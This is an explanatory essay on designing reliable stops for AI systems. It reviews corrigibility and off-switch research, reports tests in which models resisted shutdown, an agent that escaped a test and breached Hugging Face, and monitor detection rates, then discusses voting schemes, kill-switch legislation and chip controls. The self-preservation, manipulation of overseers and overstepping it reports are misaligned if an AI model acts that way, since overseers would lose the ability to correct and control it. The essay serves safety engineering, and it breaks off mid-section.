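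Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with attempts to correct it. A corrigible system has four marks:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports the damage.
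- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds other systems.

The paper then tries to write a goal for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should stop when somebody presses the button, have no reason to prevent or cause a press, build only systems that also obey the button, and otherwise do its job well.

Designers can reward the agent for shutting down, but the right size for the reward is hard to choose. In a hypothetical case, the agent's work is worth 10 to it, and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the shutdown button. The agent can give up 1 unit of work to lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. The table shows the total it can expect.

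| Reward for shutting down | Leaves the button alone | Makes a press less likely | Makes a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

With no reward for being shut down, the agent does best by resisting. With a reward of 20, it does best by getting itself shut down, and it might do something harmful so that the programmers press the button. It leaves the button alone only if the reward roughly matches the value of its work, and that value can change at any time. Soares and colleagues mention an agent that wins the lottery and so has more to lose from a shutdown.

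#### Compensation and its side effects

Stuart Armstrong's utility indifference technique continually adjusts the agent's reward so that it expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the shutdown button. The agent then has no reason to give up any reward to make a press more or less likely. But Soares and colleagues found that such an agent behaves as if nobody will ever press the button, which causes two problems.

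One problem is that the agent has no reason to keep the shutdown command working. Suppose it writes the software for the heavy machinery on a building site. If making the machines obey that command takes any extra effort, the agent will leave the feature out, however dangerous that would be in an emergency.

The agent can also gain by linking the shutdown button to bad luck. Suppose it receives 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it expects 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, when the agent receives 10, so the compensation for a shutdown would also rise to 10. The agent would expect 10 whichever way the coin landed, so it builds the arm.

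Programmers could add penalties for deception or for blocking the shutdown button. Soares and colleagues object that an agent with a reason to manipulate people would look for methods that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. They compare adding such penalties to putting a cooling element in a toaster that burns bread. They would rather build an agent that never has an incentive to manipulate people, but they found no goal that met all their conditions.

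Defining a stop is also hard. Freezing the machinery on the building site at once may endanger people nearby, but if the agent is allowed to first take down whatever it has started to build, parts of the agent may have to keep running for hours or days.

### Can an agent learn from interruptions without learning to avoid them?

An agent may also learn from experience to avoid shutdown. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that learns by trial and error. It receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, which its owner considers more important. But it rains half the time, and then somebody has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. This lowers the average reward for a trip outside to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors. A robot that could disable its shutdown button might learn to do that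 instead.

In their solution, a press of the button temporarily replaces the agent's own choices with a fixed set of safe actions, such as standing still. The agent is safely interruptible if, in the long run, it learns to act as though no interruption will happen again. Whether it does so depends on how it learns:

- Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the value of an action by assuming that the best available action will follow. A forced stop does not change that assumption, so Q-learning is already safely interruptible.
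- Sarsa, another standard method, uses the action that actually followed, including a forced one. It therefore learns that going outside often ends in a shutdown. A small change fixes this, by having the method use the action that the agent would have chosen itself.

The proofs require some presses of the button to have no effect, especially early on, which would trouble a safety engineer. Without these failures, an agent that people interrupt every time may never explore enough to learn its task. Under the schedule that Orseau and Armstrong use for an idealised agent, about 7% of presses would still fail after a million steps, compared with 0.44% for the relay. An operator who keeps pressing would probably succeed within the next two steps. A plant could instead make every press work and give up the guarantee about learning.

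Orseau and Armstrong show that a superintelligent agent would not inevitably resist being switched off. Their counterexample is an idealised agent that can learn to act well in a very wide range of environments. They leave open whether every learning method can be made safe so easily, and name policy search, which adjusts an agent's behaviour directly, as a doubtful case. Developers commonly train language models with policy search methods.

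### The off-switch game

A person who switches off an agent usually has a reason, and the agent can learn from it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, build this idea into a simple game between a robot and a human. The robot tries to do what is good for the human but is not certain what that is. It has three options:

- act at once, without giving the human a chance to intervene;
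- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- tell the human what it plans and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot's planned action has a 0.8 probability of being worth +10 to the human and a 0.2 probability of being worth −20. If the robot acts at once, the average value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If it waits and the human always judges correctly, she allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so the average is 0.8 × 10 = 8. The robot does better by waiting, even though it is fairly confident that the action is good.

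Suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. The expected value of waiting is then 0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e, or 8 − 12e.

| Human's error rate | Value of waiting | Value of acting at once | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4 | Wait |
| 10% | 6.8 | 4 | Wait |
| One third | 4 | 4 | Either |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | Act |

The robot therefore prefers to act once the human is wrong more than a third of the time. This threshold is the expected loss from acting divided by the sum of the expected gain and the expected loss, here 4 / (8 + 4). If the robot becomes 99% sure that the action is good, the threshold drops to 0.2 / (9.9 + 0.2), or about 2%, which gives the robot a reason to bypass all but the most reliable overseers.

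A system is sometimes right to resist being shut down. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. But in their model of human error, people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. Such mistakes do less harm than mistakes made at the same rate whatever the stakes, so the robot has more reason to wait for a person's decision.

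A designer could make the robot less certain so that it defers more often, but a robot that is too uncertain is of little use. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same need for balance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that more value is lost when the robot has more actions to choose from, which suggests that deference will lose more value in complex jobs.

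The game also assumes that the robot's goal is the human's benefit, which is a more serious limitation for the design of a stop. Suppose a model gains 10 from an action whether or not it is good for the human. Acting at once yields 10, while waiting for a perfect overseer yields an average of 8, because she will block the action one time in five. Uncertainty about what she wants does not change this. Soares and colleagues had earlier made the related objection that an agent with the goal of making people feel satisfied might be uncertain which drugs work best, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

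#### When the human and the AI know different things

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In one of its examples, an AI assistant has a program that should delete some files on a woman's computer. She knows only whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows only whether the program is old or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the program is worth 0.

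| Her system | Old program | Modern program |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, she refuses on version 1.0, where the average result is −1, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is +2. The average over all four cases is then 1. If the assistant instead runs old programs without asking and asks only about modern ones, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75, the best possible given what each of them knows. So an assistant that wants only what she wants, and knows that she is perfectly rational, still runs programs without asking her half the time.

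Giving the human more information can make the assistant less likely to defer to her. If she did not know her own version, she could do no better than agree to everything, for an average payoff of 0.5, and the assistant would lose nothing by always asking. Once she learns the version, her refusals prevent crashes but also block old programs that would have worked, which gives the assistant a reason to bypass her. Garber and colleagues prove that an AI may defer less when the human knows more, when the AI knows less, or when the two can exchange only limited messages.

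Full communication removes the problem, because if the assistant tells her the type of program, she can make every decision herself, and the average rises to 2. For a plant, this is a reason to show operators both a model's request and the readings behind it, and to take those readings from instruments that the model cannot alter.

### Thornley's shutdown problem

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks how to design an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems that cover a wider range of agents than the earlier results of Soares and colleagues.

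Suppose an agent prefers what happens if its shutdown button stays unpressed, and it sees a 30% chance of a press if it does nothing and 10% if it interferes. Under the theorem about button-pressing, it will interfere, because that makes the outcome it prefers more likely. An agent that prefers the shutdown will try to cause it. The theorem has six conditions, most of them mild, such as that the agent thinks at least one step ahead. The most debatable is that the agent cares only about results and not about whether it interfered with the button.

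An agent with no preference about the button would avoid this problem, but the theorem about usefulness shows why such an agent is hard to build. For example, an agent might discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefer more facts to fewer when the runs are the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent can rank any two outcomes consistently, it can be indifferent between the short run and the long one in at most six pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has a preference about how long it runs, and therefore often about whether somebody presses the button.

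The theorem about patience concerns how much the agent would give up to get the outcome it prefers. Suppose it would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today. It would then give up today's 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering tomorrow's 101. A more patient agent would sacrifice more. Developers could make agents impatient, but an agent that cannot plan ahead is less useful.

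#### Ways out and objections

Developers could train an agent to dislike interfering with its shutdown button. Thornley doubts that they could rely on this dislike, because nobody can yet check whether it is general or strong enough. For example, the agent might learn not to block the button but still talk people out of pressing it. It might also resist every temptation to interfere during training, then give in to a much stronger one later.

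Another possible solution is an agent that has preferences only between runs of equal length. It would choose among different lengths at random, so it would have no reason to extend its run. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes experiments in which Cullen and colleagues trained small agents to do this in simple computer games. The agents collected nearly as many coins as possible for each length of game and showed almost no tendency to make the game longer or shorter.

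Thorstad objects that this form of safety makes agents much less useful. In one version of the game, an agent can play for two steps, or extend the game to five steps and collect more coins. An agent trained this way picks the short game about half the time, even if the long one offers a thousand times as many coins. A warehouse robot with the same indifference would apparently have little reason to recharge its battery before it ran out.

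In *Shutdown seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose the opposite approach, an AI that has its own shutdown as a goal. If the AI escaped control and reached its off button, it would shut itself down, which would also warn its developers of what it could do. However, such an AI has a reason to manipulate people into shutting it down, which is the problem in the last row of the reward table. They consider this less serious than critics do.

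Thorstad also questions how much Thornley's theorems show about an agent that people have asked to stop. An agent might prefer to keep running and still stop on request, just as a dog may prefer to eat something it finds on a walk but drop it when its owner says so. The agent learns from the request that somebody thinks it is about to cause harm. If it cares about people's wishes, ignoring the request is also bad in itself, so the condition that only results matter no longer holds.

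This is a good argument against the view that capable agents will inevitably resist shutdown. But it works only if the agent cares about people's wishes and trusts their judgement, and the designer of a stop cannot yet verify either. Thorstad also focuses mainly on whether an agent would cause a catastrophe for all humanity after an emphatic warning, and an agent could do far less harm than that and still wreck a generator.

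### A drive to persist, or an unfinished task?

AI models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, reports an incident in which models went beyond the limits their developer had set. Researchers disagree about whether such behaviour shows a drive to persist or an attempt to finish a task.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* supports the second explanation. The researchers examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in one of the shutdown tests and concluded that the model was misguidedly trying to complete what it saw as its main goal. The resistance disappeared when the instructions clearly stated that shutdown had priority. According to Thorstad, it also disappeared in three leading models when they were told that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system.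 A model with a strong drive to survive should have resisted more, unless it recognised the test.

Clear instructions did not work equally well on every model. In a study of thirteen models by Schlatter and colleagues, summarised by Thorstad, an instruction to allow shutdown reduced resistance to 0% of runs in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. With the strongest wording, which put shutdown above every other instruction, Grok 4 still resisted in 2% of runs. Thorstad points out that this was one study of one task with nothing harmful at stake, and that most of the problem was with a single model.

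*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) finds no evidence of a survival drive like an animal's, and describes resistance to shutdown as a side effect of pursuing a goal. It also reports that researchers at Palisade, the organisation behind some of the tests, suggest the behaviour may come partly from training on mathematics and coding tasks. The two explanations are close, because such training rewards a model for finishing.

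The remedy depends on why the model resists. If the cause is an unfinished task, resistance should disappear when the work is done or the instructions are clear. If the model has a more general tendency to keep itself running, it may resist even when it has nothing left to do. Researchers can look for this tendency by shutting down idle models. However, a model that regulates a cooling system never finishes its task, so even the less harmful cause, an unfinished task, gives it a permanent reason to resist.

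The reason a stop fails makes little difference in the moment to the person who needs it. A controller that delays a stop for ten minutes to finish a batch has failed on demand, just like a relay that sticks. A 2% rate of resistance would be more than four times the relay's failure probability and would meet only safety integrity level 1, even if the model resisted no more often in real use than in the test.

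### What changes for the designer

A stop must work without the model's cooperation. If the reactor's operators send a command that the model has to carry out, the stop fails whenever the relay or the model fails. With a relay that fails on 0.44% of demands and a model that refuses 2% of them, about 2.4% of stops fail. If the relay instead cuts the model's connection to the process directly, and the model cannot reach the relay, 0.44% of stops fail whatever the model does.

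The model can still help make the stop orderly. The designer might give it 30 seconds to bring the heating and pumps to a steady state, after which a separate timer disconnects it. The hazard analysis should set this delay, and the model must be unable to extend it. The timer also partly solves the problem of defining a stop, because the model does not decide when it has finished.

The disconnection has to cover everything the model has started, including copies of itself, scheduled jobs and other programs. The software in Soares and colleagues' building-site example shows why the designer should not leave this to the model. People should keep their own list of these programs and maintain the stop mechanism themselves. They also have to decide who may order a stop, whether several people or systems should vote on it, and what will do the model's work afterwards, since even a successful stop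 can do harm if people depend on the model.

#### Testing the relay and the model separately

Engineers can test the relay and timer in the usual way, and the formula for failure on demand still applies to them. Whether the model will resist shutdown is a separate question, and a good test record is weaker evidence about the model than about a relay.

Shutdown tests still provide some evidence. Krakovna and Kramar argued in 2023 that agents may well resist shutdown in situations unlike those in their training. They assumed that training leaves an agent equally likely to learn any goal that fits what it has encountered. Thorstad replies that models learn general concepts, so one that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake. By the same reasoning, a model that stops willingly in many varied tests has probably learned something about stopping. This argument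 is weaker if the model has also learned to recognise tests.

The most informative test is an unannounced stop during real work, because the model then has no test to recognise. Such tests interrupt production, so the plant needs a fallback before it can run them. They also leave out permanent stops, which the model has the most reason to resist and may resist even if it accepts a ten-minute interruption. The safety calculation should therefore give no credit for the model's cooperation.

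## Who should be able to stop an AI model, and how is the stop protected?

A relay can disconnect a model without the model's cooperation, but somebody has to trigger the relay. If anyone can trigger it, a saboteur can stop a plant as easily as outsiders have stopped Polish trains by radio. If the stop needs a password, a token and a manager's approval, it may come too late, or the manager may withhold approval to save a day's production. An adversarial model could exploit either arrangement. It could cause false stops until staff bypass the mechanism, or lock the manager's account when a real stop is needed.

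### Voting in ordinary safety systems

Safety engineers already face a version of this problem with sensors. A reactor may have several temperature sensors, and the designer has to decide how many must report danger before the heating shuts off. Engineers write this choice as "M out of N".

A one-out-of-two system stops the process readily because either sensor can trigger a stop, even by mistake. A two-out-of-two system rarely stops by mistake because both sensors must agree, but a single dead sensor can prevent a necessary stop. A two-out-of-three system, in which any two sensors can trigger a stop, balances these risks. The figures in the table are for sensors that fail independently, each with a 1% chance of missing a real danger and a 1% chance of reporting a false one.

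| Arrangement | Chance of missing a real danger | Chance of a spurious trip |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| One out of two | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two out of two | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Two out of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The last row follows from the number of pairs. Three sensors make three pairs, and each pair has a 0.01% chance of failing together.

A designer can build this vote without software. Each sensor opens its own relay, and the heating current can flow through relays A and B, A and C, or B and C. If relay A opens, current still flows through B and C. If any two relays open, no path is left and the heating stops. A model would need physical access to the wiring to change how the votes are counted.

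### When some voters are adversarial

Now suppose that people and monitoring programs vote on whether to stop a model. There are N voters, M votes stop the model, and up to f voters may be working against the operators. Two conditions have to hold:

- The adversarial voters must not be able to force a stop by themselves. They have f votes, so M must be greater than f.
- They must not be able to block a stop by withholding their votes. That leaves N − f honest voters, so M can be at most N − f.

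M must therefore be at least f + 1 and at most N − f, which is possible only if N is at least 2f + 1.

| Adversarial voters (f) | Fewest voters needed (N) | Votes that stop the model (M) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 |

With one adversarial voter, one-out-of-two fails because that voter can force a stop, and two-out-of-two fails because that voter can block one.

The condition assumes that every honest voter is awake, informed and right. In a more general version, a is the number of voters who might wrongly call for a stop, and b is the number who might fail to call for a necessary one. M must be greater than a and at most N − b, so N must be at least a + b + 1. Suppose an intruder may have stolen one supervisor's credentials, and another supervisor may be asleep. The intruder could call for a needless stop or withhold a vote for a necessary one, and so counts towards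 both a and b. The sleeping supervisor counts only towards b. That makes a = 1 and b = 2, so the plant needs four voters, any two of whom can stop the model.

The same formula lets a plant favour one kind of protection over the other. If two votes out of five are enough to trigger a stop, the plant can tolerate one voter that wrongly votes to stop and three that fail to vote when they should. Whether that is a good choice depends on how serious a false alarm would be.

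Something also has to count the votes reliably, as the relay circuit does. Agreement is harder to reach when voters must rely on messages to each other, because a dishonest voter can tell some "stop" and others "continue". Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved in 1982 that, without unforgeable signatures, such a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f dishonest ones.

### Copies of one model are not independent voters

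Suppose a plant has five copies of a language model watching the model that runs the reactor, and three votes stop that model. This vote can tolerate two adversarial copies, but all five have the same weights, so a blind spot or an unintended goal in one is probably in the others too. In effect, either none of the copies fails or all five do, and no voting threshold protects against five failures.

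Ordinary sensors have a milder form of this problem, called common-cause failure. If 5% of each sensor's missed dangers come from a shared cause, such as a calibration error, the chance that a two-out-of-three system misses a danger rises by about 0.05 percentage points. The shared cause then causes more of the system's misses than separate failures do.

Test results from Anthropic show how strong the effect can be. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that the company's automated monitoring, described in a risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6, was tested on 40 simulated attacks in ten trials. It caught 8 of the attacks in every trial, 12 in only some trials, and 20 in none. Its average detection rate was therefore at least 23% per trial. Ten independent monitors with a 23% detection rate would together have missed about 3 of the 40 attacks,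 whereas ten trials of the same monitoring missed 20.

Models from different companies are more independent, but they may have learned from much of the same text, and developers sometimes train one model on another's outputs. People can also lose their independence. If three supervisors all rely on a summary written by the suspect model, their votes together are worth little more than one vote, and the model controls the information they use to decide.

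A simple correction is to give all copies of a model one joint vote. The plant could then have three voters: the copies, a separate temperature alarm and an operator with her own instruments. Any two voters can stop the model, and the plant can tolerate one adversarial voter.

### Making sure the order is genuine

A remote vote also needs authentication. The voter can sign the order with a key held in a hardware token. The order should include the model's name and a serial number, so that an attacker who recorded an earlier order cannot send it again. But a forgotten token or an expired certificate can then block a genuine order.

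Operators can reduce this risk by separating a short pause from a long stop. Any one of three supervisors could pause the model for ten minutes, but extending the pause would require a second supervisor's agreement. An intruder with one stolen token could then pause the model for only ten minutes, if each token allows a single pause until someone reviews it. Without that limit, the intruder could keep renewing the pause, as the Germanwings co-pilot could keep renewing the lock. However, the model restarts if the second supervisor does not answer the phone. A plant that considers this too dangerous can require the second vote for restarting instead, but then one stolen token can keep the model stopped.

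Another approach is to let the model run only while it receives a signed permission, renewed every few seconds. Cutting the cable stops the model, so an adversarial model gains nothing by blocking messages, although it might try to steal the signing key. But an outside saboteur can stop the plant just by jamming the signal.

The number of votes required can also depend on how much the order would stop. Axios describes a commercial product, MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch, that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account. It also blocks the credentials the agent needs. One operator could reasonably be allowed to stop a session, but stopping the whole account should require several people because a forged order would do far more damage. Salesforce, which owns MuleSoft, says the order stays in effect even if the agent tries to evade it, but only adversarial testing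 could establish this.

### How OpenAI stops its own models

In July 2026 an agent built on OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, OpenAI described its new stopping rules in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a piece of text, and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. These examine the model's actions and available reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

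If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a good rule for a research company under commercial pressure, because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue.

The post leaves open whether one team can order the pause alone. If any of the three teams can, an intruder with one team's credentials can halt the research. If all three must agree, one reluctant team can prevent a pause. Requiring two of the three would protect against both problems, as long as the teams do not all depend on the same misleading evidence.

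In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that carries out the order to stop a model. The system is connected to every research job that runs a model, and it halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to pause or stop the job. If the system goes down, output stops as well, so an agent cannot keep running by crashing it. A fault in the system could therefore interrupt all of OpenAI's research at once.

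Stopping an agent takes much less time than deciding to stop it. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags a concern, and the teams then have another 30 minutes to decide. If both steps take the full time, an agent that makes 90 changes in half an hour will make about 180 before anyone orders a pause, and one or two more before its output stops.

A fully automatic stop could remove the second half-hour. OpenAI wants this for severe cases and told two members of Congress in September that it was building the capability, according to *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (Constantin, 2026). Automation would let the monitor stop a job on its own, so anyone who could make harmless activity look like an attack could also stop the job. Research is a sensible place to start because a mistaken stop there would usually waste only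 time.

According to Axios, OpenAI believes that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the monitoring after it knew how the breach had happened. Anthropic's system faced a harder test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, attacked it for three weeks and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

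Cutting off a model's output also stops an agent that has broken into someone else's computer, if the model still runs on OpenAI's machines. It does not stop ordinary programs the agent left behind, or a copy of the model running elsewhere. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, also from November, therefore combines monitoring with sandboxing, which confines a model to an isolated environment, and with safeguards that block harmful actions.

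### The AI Kill Switch Act

OpenAI can change its own rules at any time. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the largest AI companies to keep a working stop and let the government order them to use it. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach.

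#### Who is covered and what they must be able to do

The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company is covered if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar route, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. Purely personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions within 90 days of enactment and annually after that.

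Covered companies would have to maintain the ability to do four things:

- stop inference, which means stopping the model from processing requests and producing output;
- end users' access;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or the department identifies as a risk;
- shut the system down.

#### What they must report

Companies would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Interference with a lawful shutdown instruction counts as one even if it causes no damage. So does a model's concealment of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. Unintended conduct by a model counts if it kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The last category is loss of control, in which a model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing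 its safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

These definitions cover a blocked stop but generally not a forged one. If an outsider impersonated an official and tricked a company into shutting down its model, nobody would have interfered with a lawful instruction and the model would have done nothing wrong. The department might never hear about sabotage through the mechanism the bill requires.

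#### Graduated measures and emergency orders

The department would have to consider a graduated framework for responding to a credible risk. A company might slow the model, restrict a capability, suspend the model or shut it down. It might also move dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version. The department would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. Because it would only have to consider these matters, the department could write rules that require no backup.

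After a covered incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to take proportionate action, up to a shutdown. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would alone decide whether to issue an order. The main checks would come afterwards, through a report to Congress and an appeal.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The department would then have five days to decide, and if it didn't respond, the request would be treated as refused. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order. Keeping the order in force during the review makes sense when a model is causing harm, but a company that received a mistaken order might lose a week's service before the department answered.

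#### Penalties

The maximum penalty is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company at the $500 million threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from the system, so the higher penalty is about 15 times its daily revenue. For a company earning $50 billion a year, the same penalty is about 15% of daily revenue, and paying it could be cheaper than obeying. The department could also ask the Attorney General to take such a company to court.

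A technical defect that the company corrects within 30 days of discovery does not count as a violation. This protects companies that make honest mistakes, but 30 days is a long time to leave a safety mechanism defective. A stop that is out of order for three weeks a year is unavailable about 6% of the time, compared with an average of 0.44% for the annually tested relay.

#### No rule for authenticating orders

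The bill sets no explicit rule for how a company should check that an order comes from the department. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users and confirm that it had carried out the order, all as soon as practicable. Someone impersonating an official could exploit that urgency. A cautious company might instead spend hours checking a genuine order while the model continued to do harm.

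The department could close this gap in its rules, or in the voluntary shutdown standards it would have to publish within 180 days. It could register a signing key with each company in advance and require two officials to sign every order. As a backup, the company could call the department on a number it already had. Both sides should rehearse this so they can find and replace an expired key before an emergency. The suspect model should have no access to the messages or the phone system, since it could forge an order or cast doubt on a real one.

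#### What the bill would miss

Lieu's office, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face breach. But the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to companies that offer the model to others. The breach began during an internal test of an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The sponsors could argue that an agent is no longer in a test once it breaks into another company. Even then, the bill might not apply, because nobody outside OpenAI could use the model yet.

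Lieu's office also cites a case in which the Commerce Department used an export law to shut down two of Anthropic's models, and calls this awkward. The government can therefore already stop some models, though it does so with a law written for another purpose. A dedicated law would at least set out the grounds for a stop and how to appeal it. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) notes that such a law would still depend on private companies to carry out the order.

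At the end of November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends.

### The EU's stop button

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act gives the people who oversee a high-risk AI system in use the power to stop it. High-risk systems include those that select job applicants or serve as safety components in the electricity supply. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can bring them to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. The American bill has no equivalent requirement for a safe state.

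Article 14 also contains a voting rule for remote biometric identification. At least two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This is reasonable when the action might be an arrest, because one mistaken or dishonest person cannot cause it alone, but it would be a poor rule for an emergency stop because one such person could block the stop.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and cybersecure, and to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. That would include an outsider's attempt to disable the stop button. A model that interferes with its own stop is not a third party, so this wording does not clearly cover it. A regulator could still rely on Article 14, because overseers who cannot stop the system lack the control it requires.

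Under the act as adopted in 2024, both articles were to apply from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk systems, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as machinery. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. A provider has to check the amended act for the date that applies to its product.

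Since 2 August 2026, Article 93 has also allowed the Commission to require the provider of a general-purpose model, which can do many kinds of task, to restrict, withdraw or recall it from the EU market, as Constantin reports. This power can remove a dangerous model from sale in Europe, but it does not give an operator a way to halt one immediately.

### Should the off switch be in the chip?

A company's stop system may fail if the model takes control of it or if someone steals the weights and runs them elsewhere. A switch in the hardware could still work, because even a stolen model needs chips. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, proposed an "operating license" scheme under which AI chips would stop working without a valid authorisation. According to Axios, CNAS acknowledged that existing versions of the technology would need hardening against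 sophisticated attempts to bypass them, and that countries with access to such chips would have to coordinate.

Chip security bills in the US Congress have mostly been more modest. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported advanced chips to include a way to verify their location, so that the government could detect smuggling. A location check alone does not let anyone switch off a chip, but critics feared it could lead to stronger controls.

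Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, rejected built-in switches in August 2025, shortly after Chinese regulators questioned it about possible backdoors in its products. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a switch outside the owner's control is a permanent vulnerability that hackers and hostile governments would try to exploit. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1993 American encryption device with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. Reber distinguished such a switch from a phone's remote-wipe feature, which is optional software that the user controls. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, since foreign customers may not buy chips that the US government can disable.

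The objection is strongest against a single remote command. If one key can stop every chip, anyone who steals it could shut down hospitals, banks and power companies at the same time. Supporters of hardware controls can point out that the world already depends on a few well-protected keys, because chips accept signed software from their makers. This shows that companies can manage such a risk, but adding another key still increases it.

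Splitting the authority reduces the danger. Five organisations in different countries could each hold a key, with any three able to renew a chip's licence. Two dishonest organisations could neither keep a rogue chip running nor stop an honest owner's chip by withholding their signatures. The 2f + 1 condition therefore also applies to licence renewal. This works only if the five organisations are independent. If they all used the same signing software, one bug could cause all five to fail.

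Licence length creates another trade-off. With a 30-day licence, a hospital has up to 30 days to respond if an attacker blocks renewals, but a stolen model can also run for up to 30 days after the authorities decide to stop it. With a one-minute licence, the authorities could stop the model almost at once, but a brief network failure would also stop the hospital's systems. Long licences are therefore better suited to cutting off stolen models eventually than to stopping them in an emergency.

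## What if stopping the model causes harm?

Stopping the model can hurt people who depend on its work, even if the stop works without the model's cooperation and outsiders cannot forge the order. Before ordering a stop, an operator has to decide how much suspicion justifies that harm. The amount depends heavily on what can replace the model.

### Systems with no harmless stopped state

The blade machine is safe once the blade stands still. Other systems are safe only while something keeps controlling them:

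- Aircraft: a pilot who switches off a misbehaving flight computer needs something else to fly the aircraft at once. The nearest safe state is on a runway, which may be two hours away.
- Power grid: supply has to match demand from second to second. If operators disconnect the controller that balances them and nothing replaces it, protective equipment starts cutting off generators and customers. Restarting a dead grid can take many hours, because most power stations need outside electricity to start.
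- Hospital service: switching off a model that reads emergency scans touches no patient directly, but the scans then wait for a radiologist, and a stroke patient cannot wait long.

If a model controlling an aircraft or a power grid is stopped, someone or something has to keep control until the system reaches a safe state. The harm also depends on how long the stop lasts. A hospital with two hours of battery power can cope with a one-hour blackout much better than with a three-hour one.

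### The taxis that stopped in San Francisco

A single driverless taxi can usually stop without doing much harm, but hundreds of them cannot. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. But in some cases a car also requests confirmation from a remote employee and waits for the answer before proceeding.

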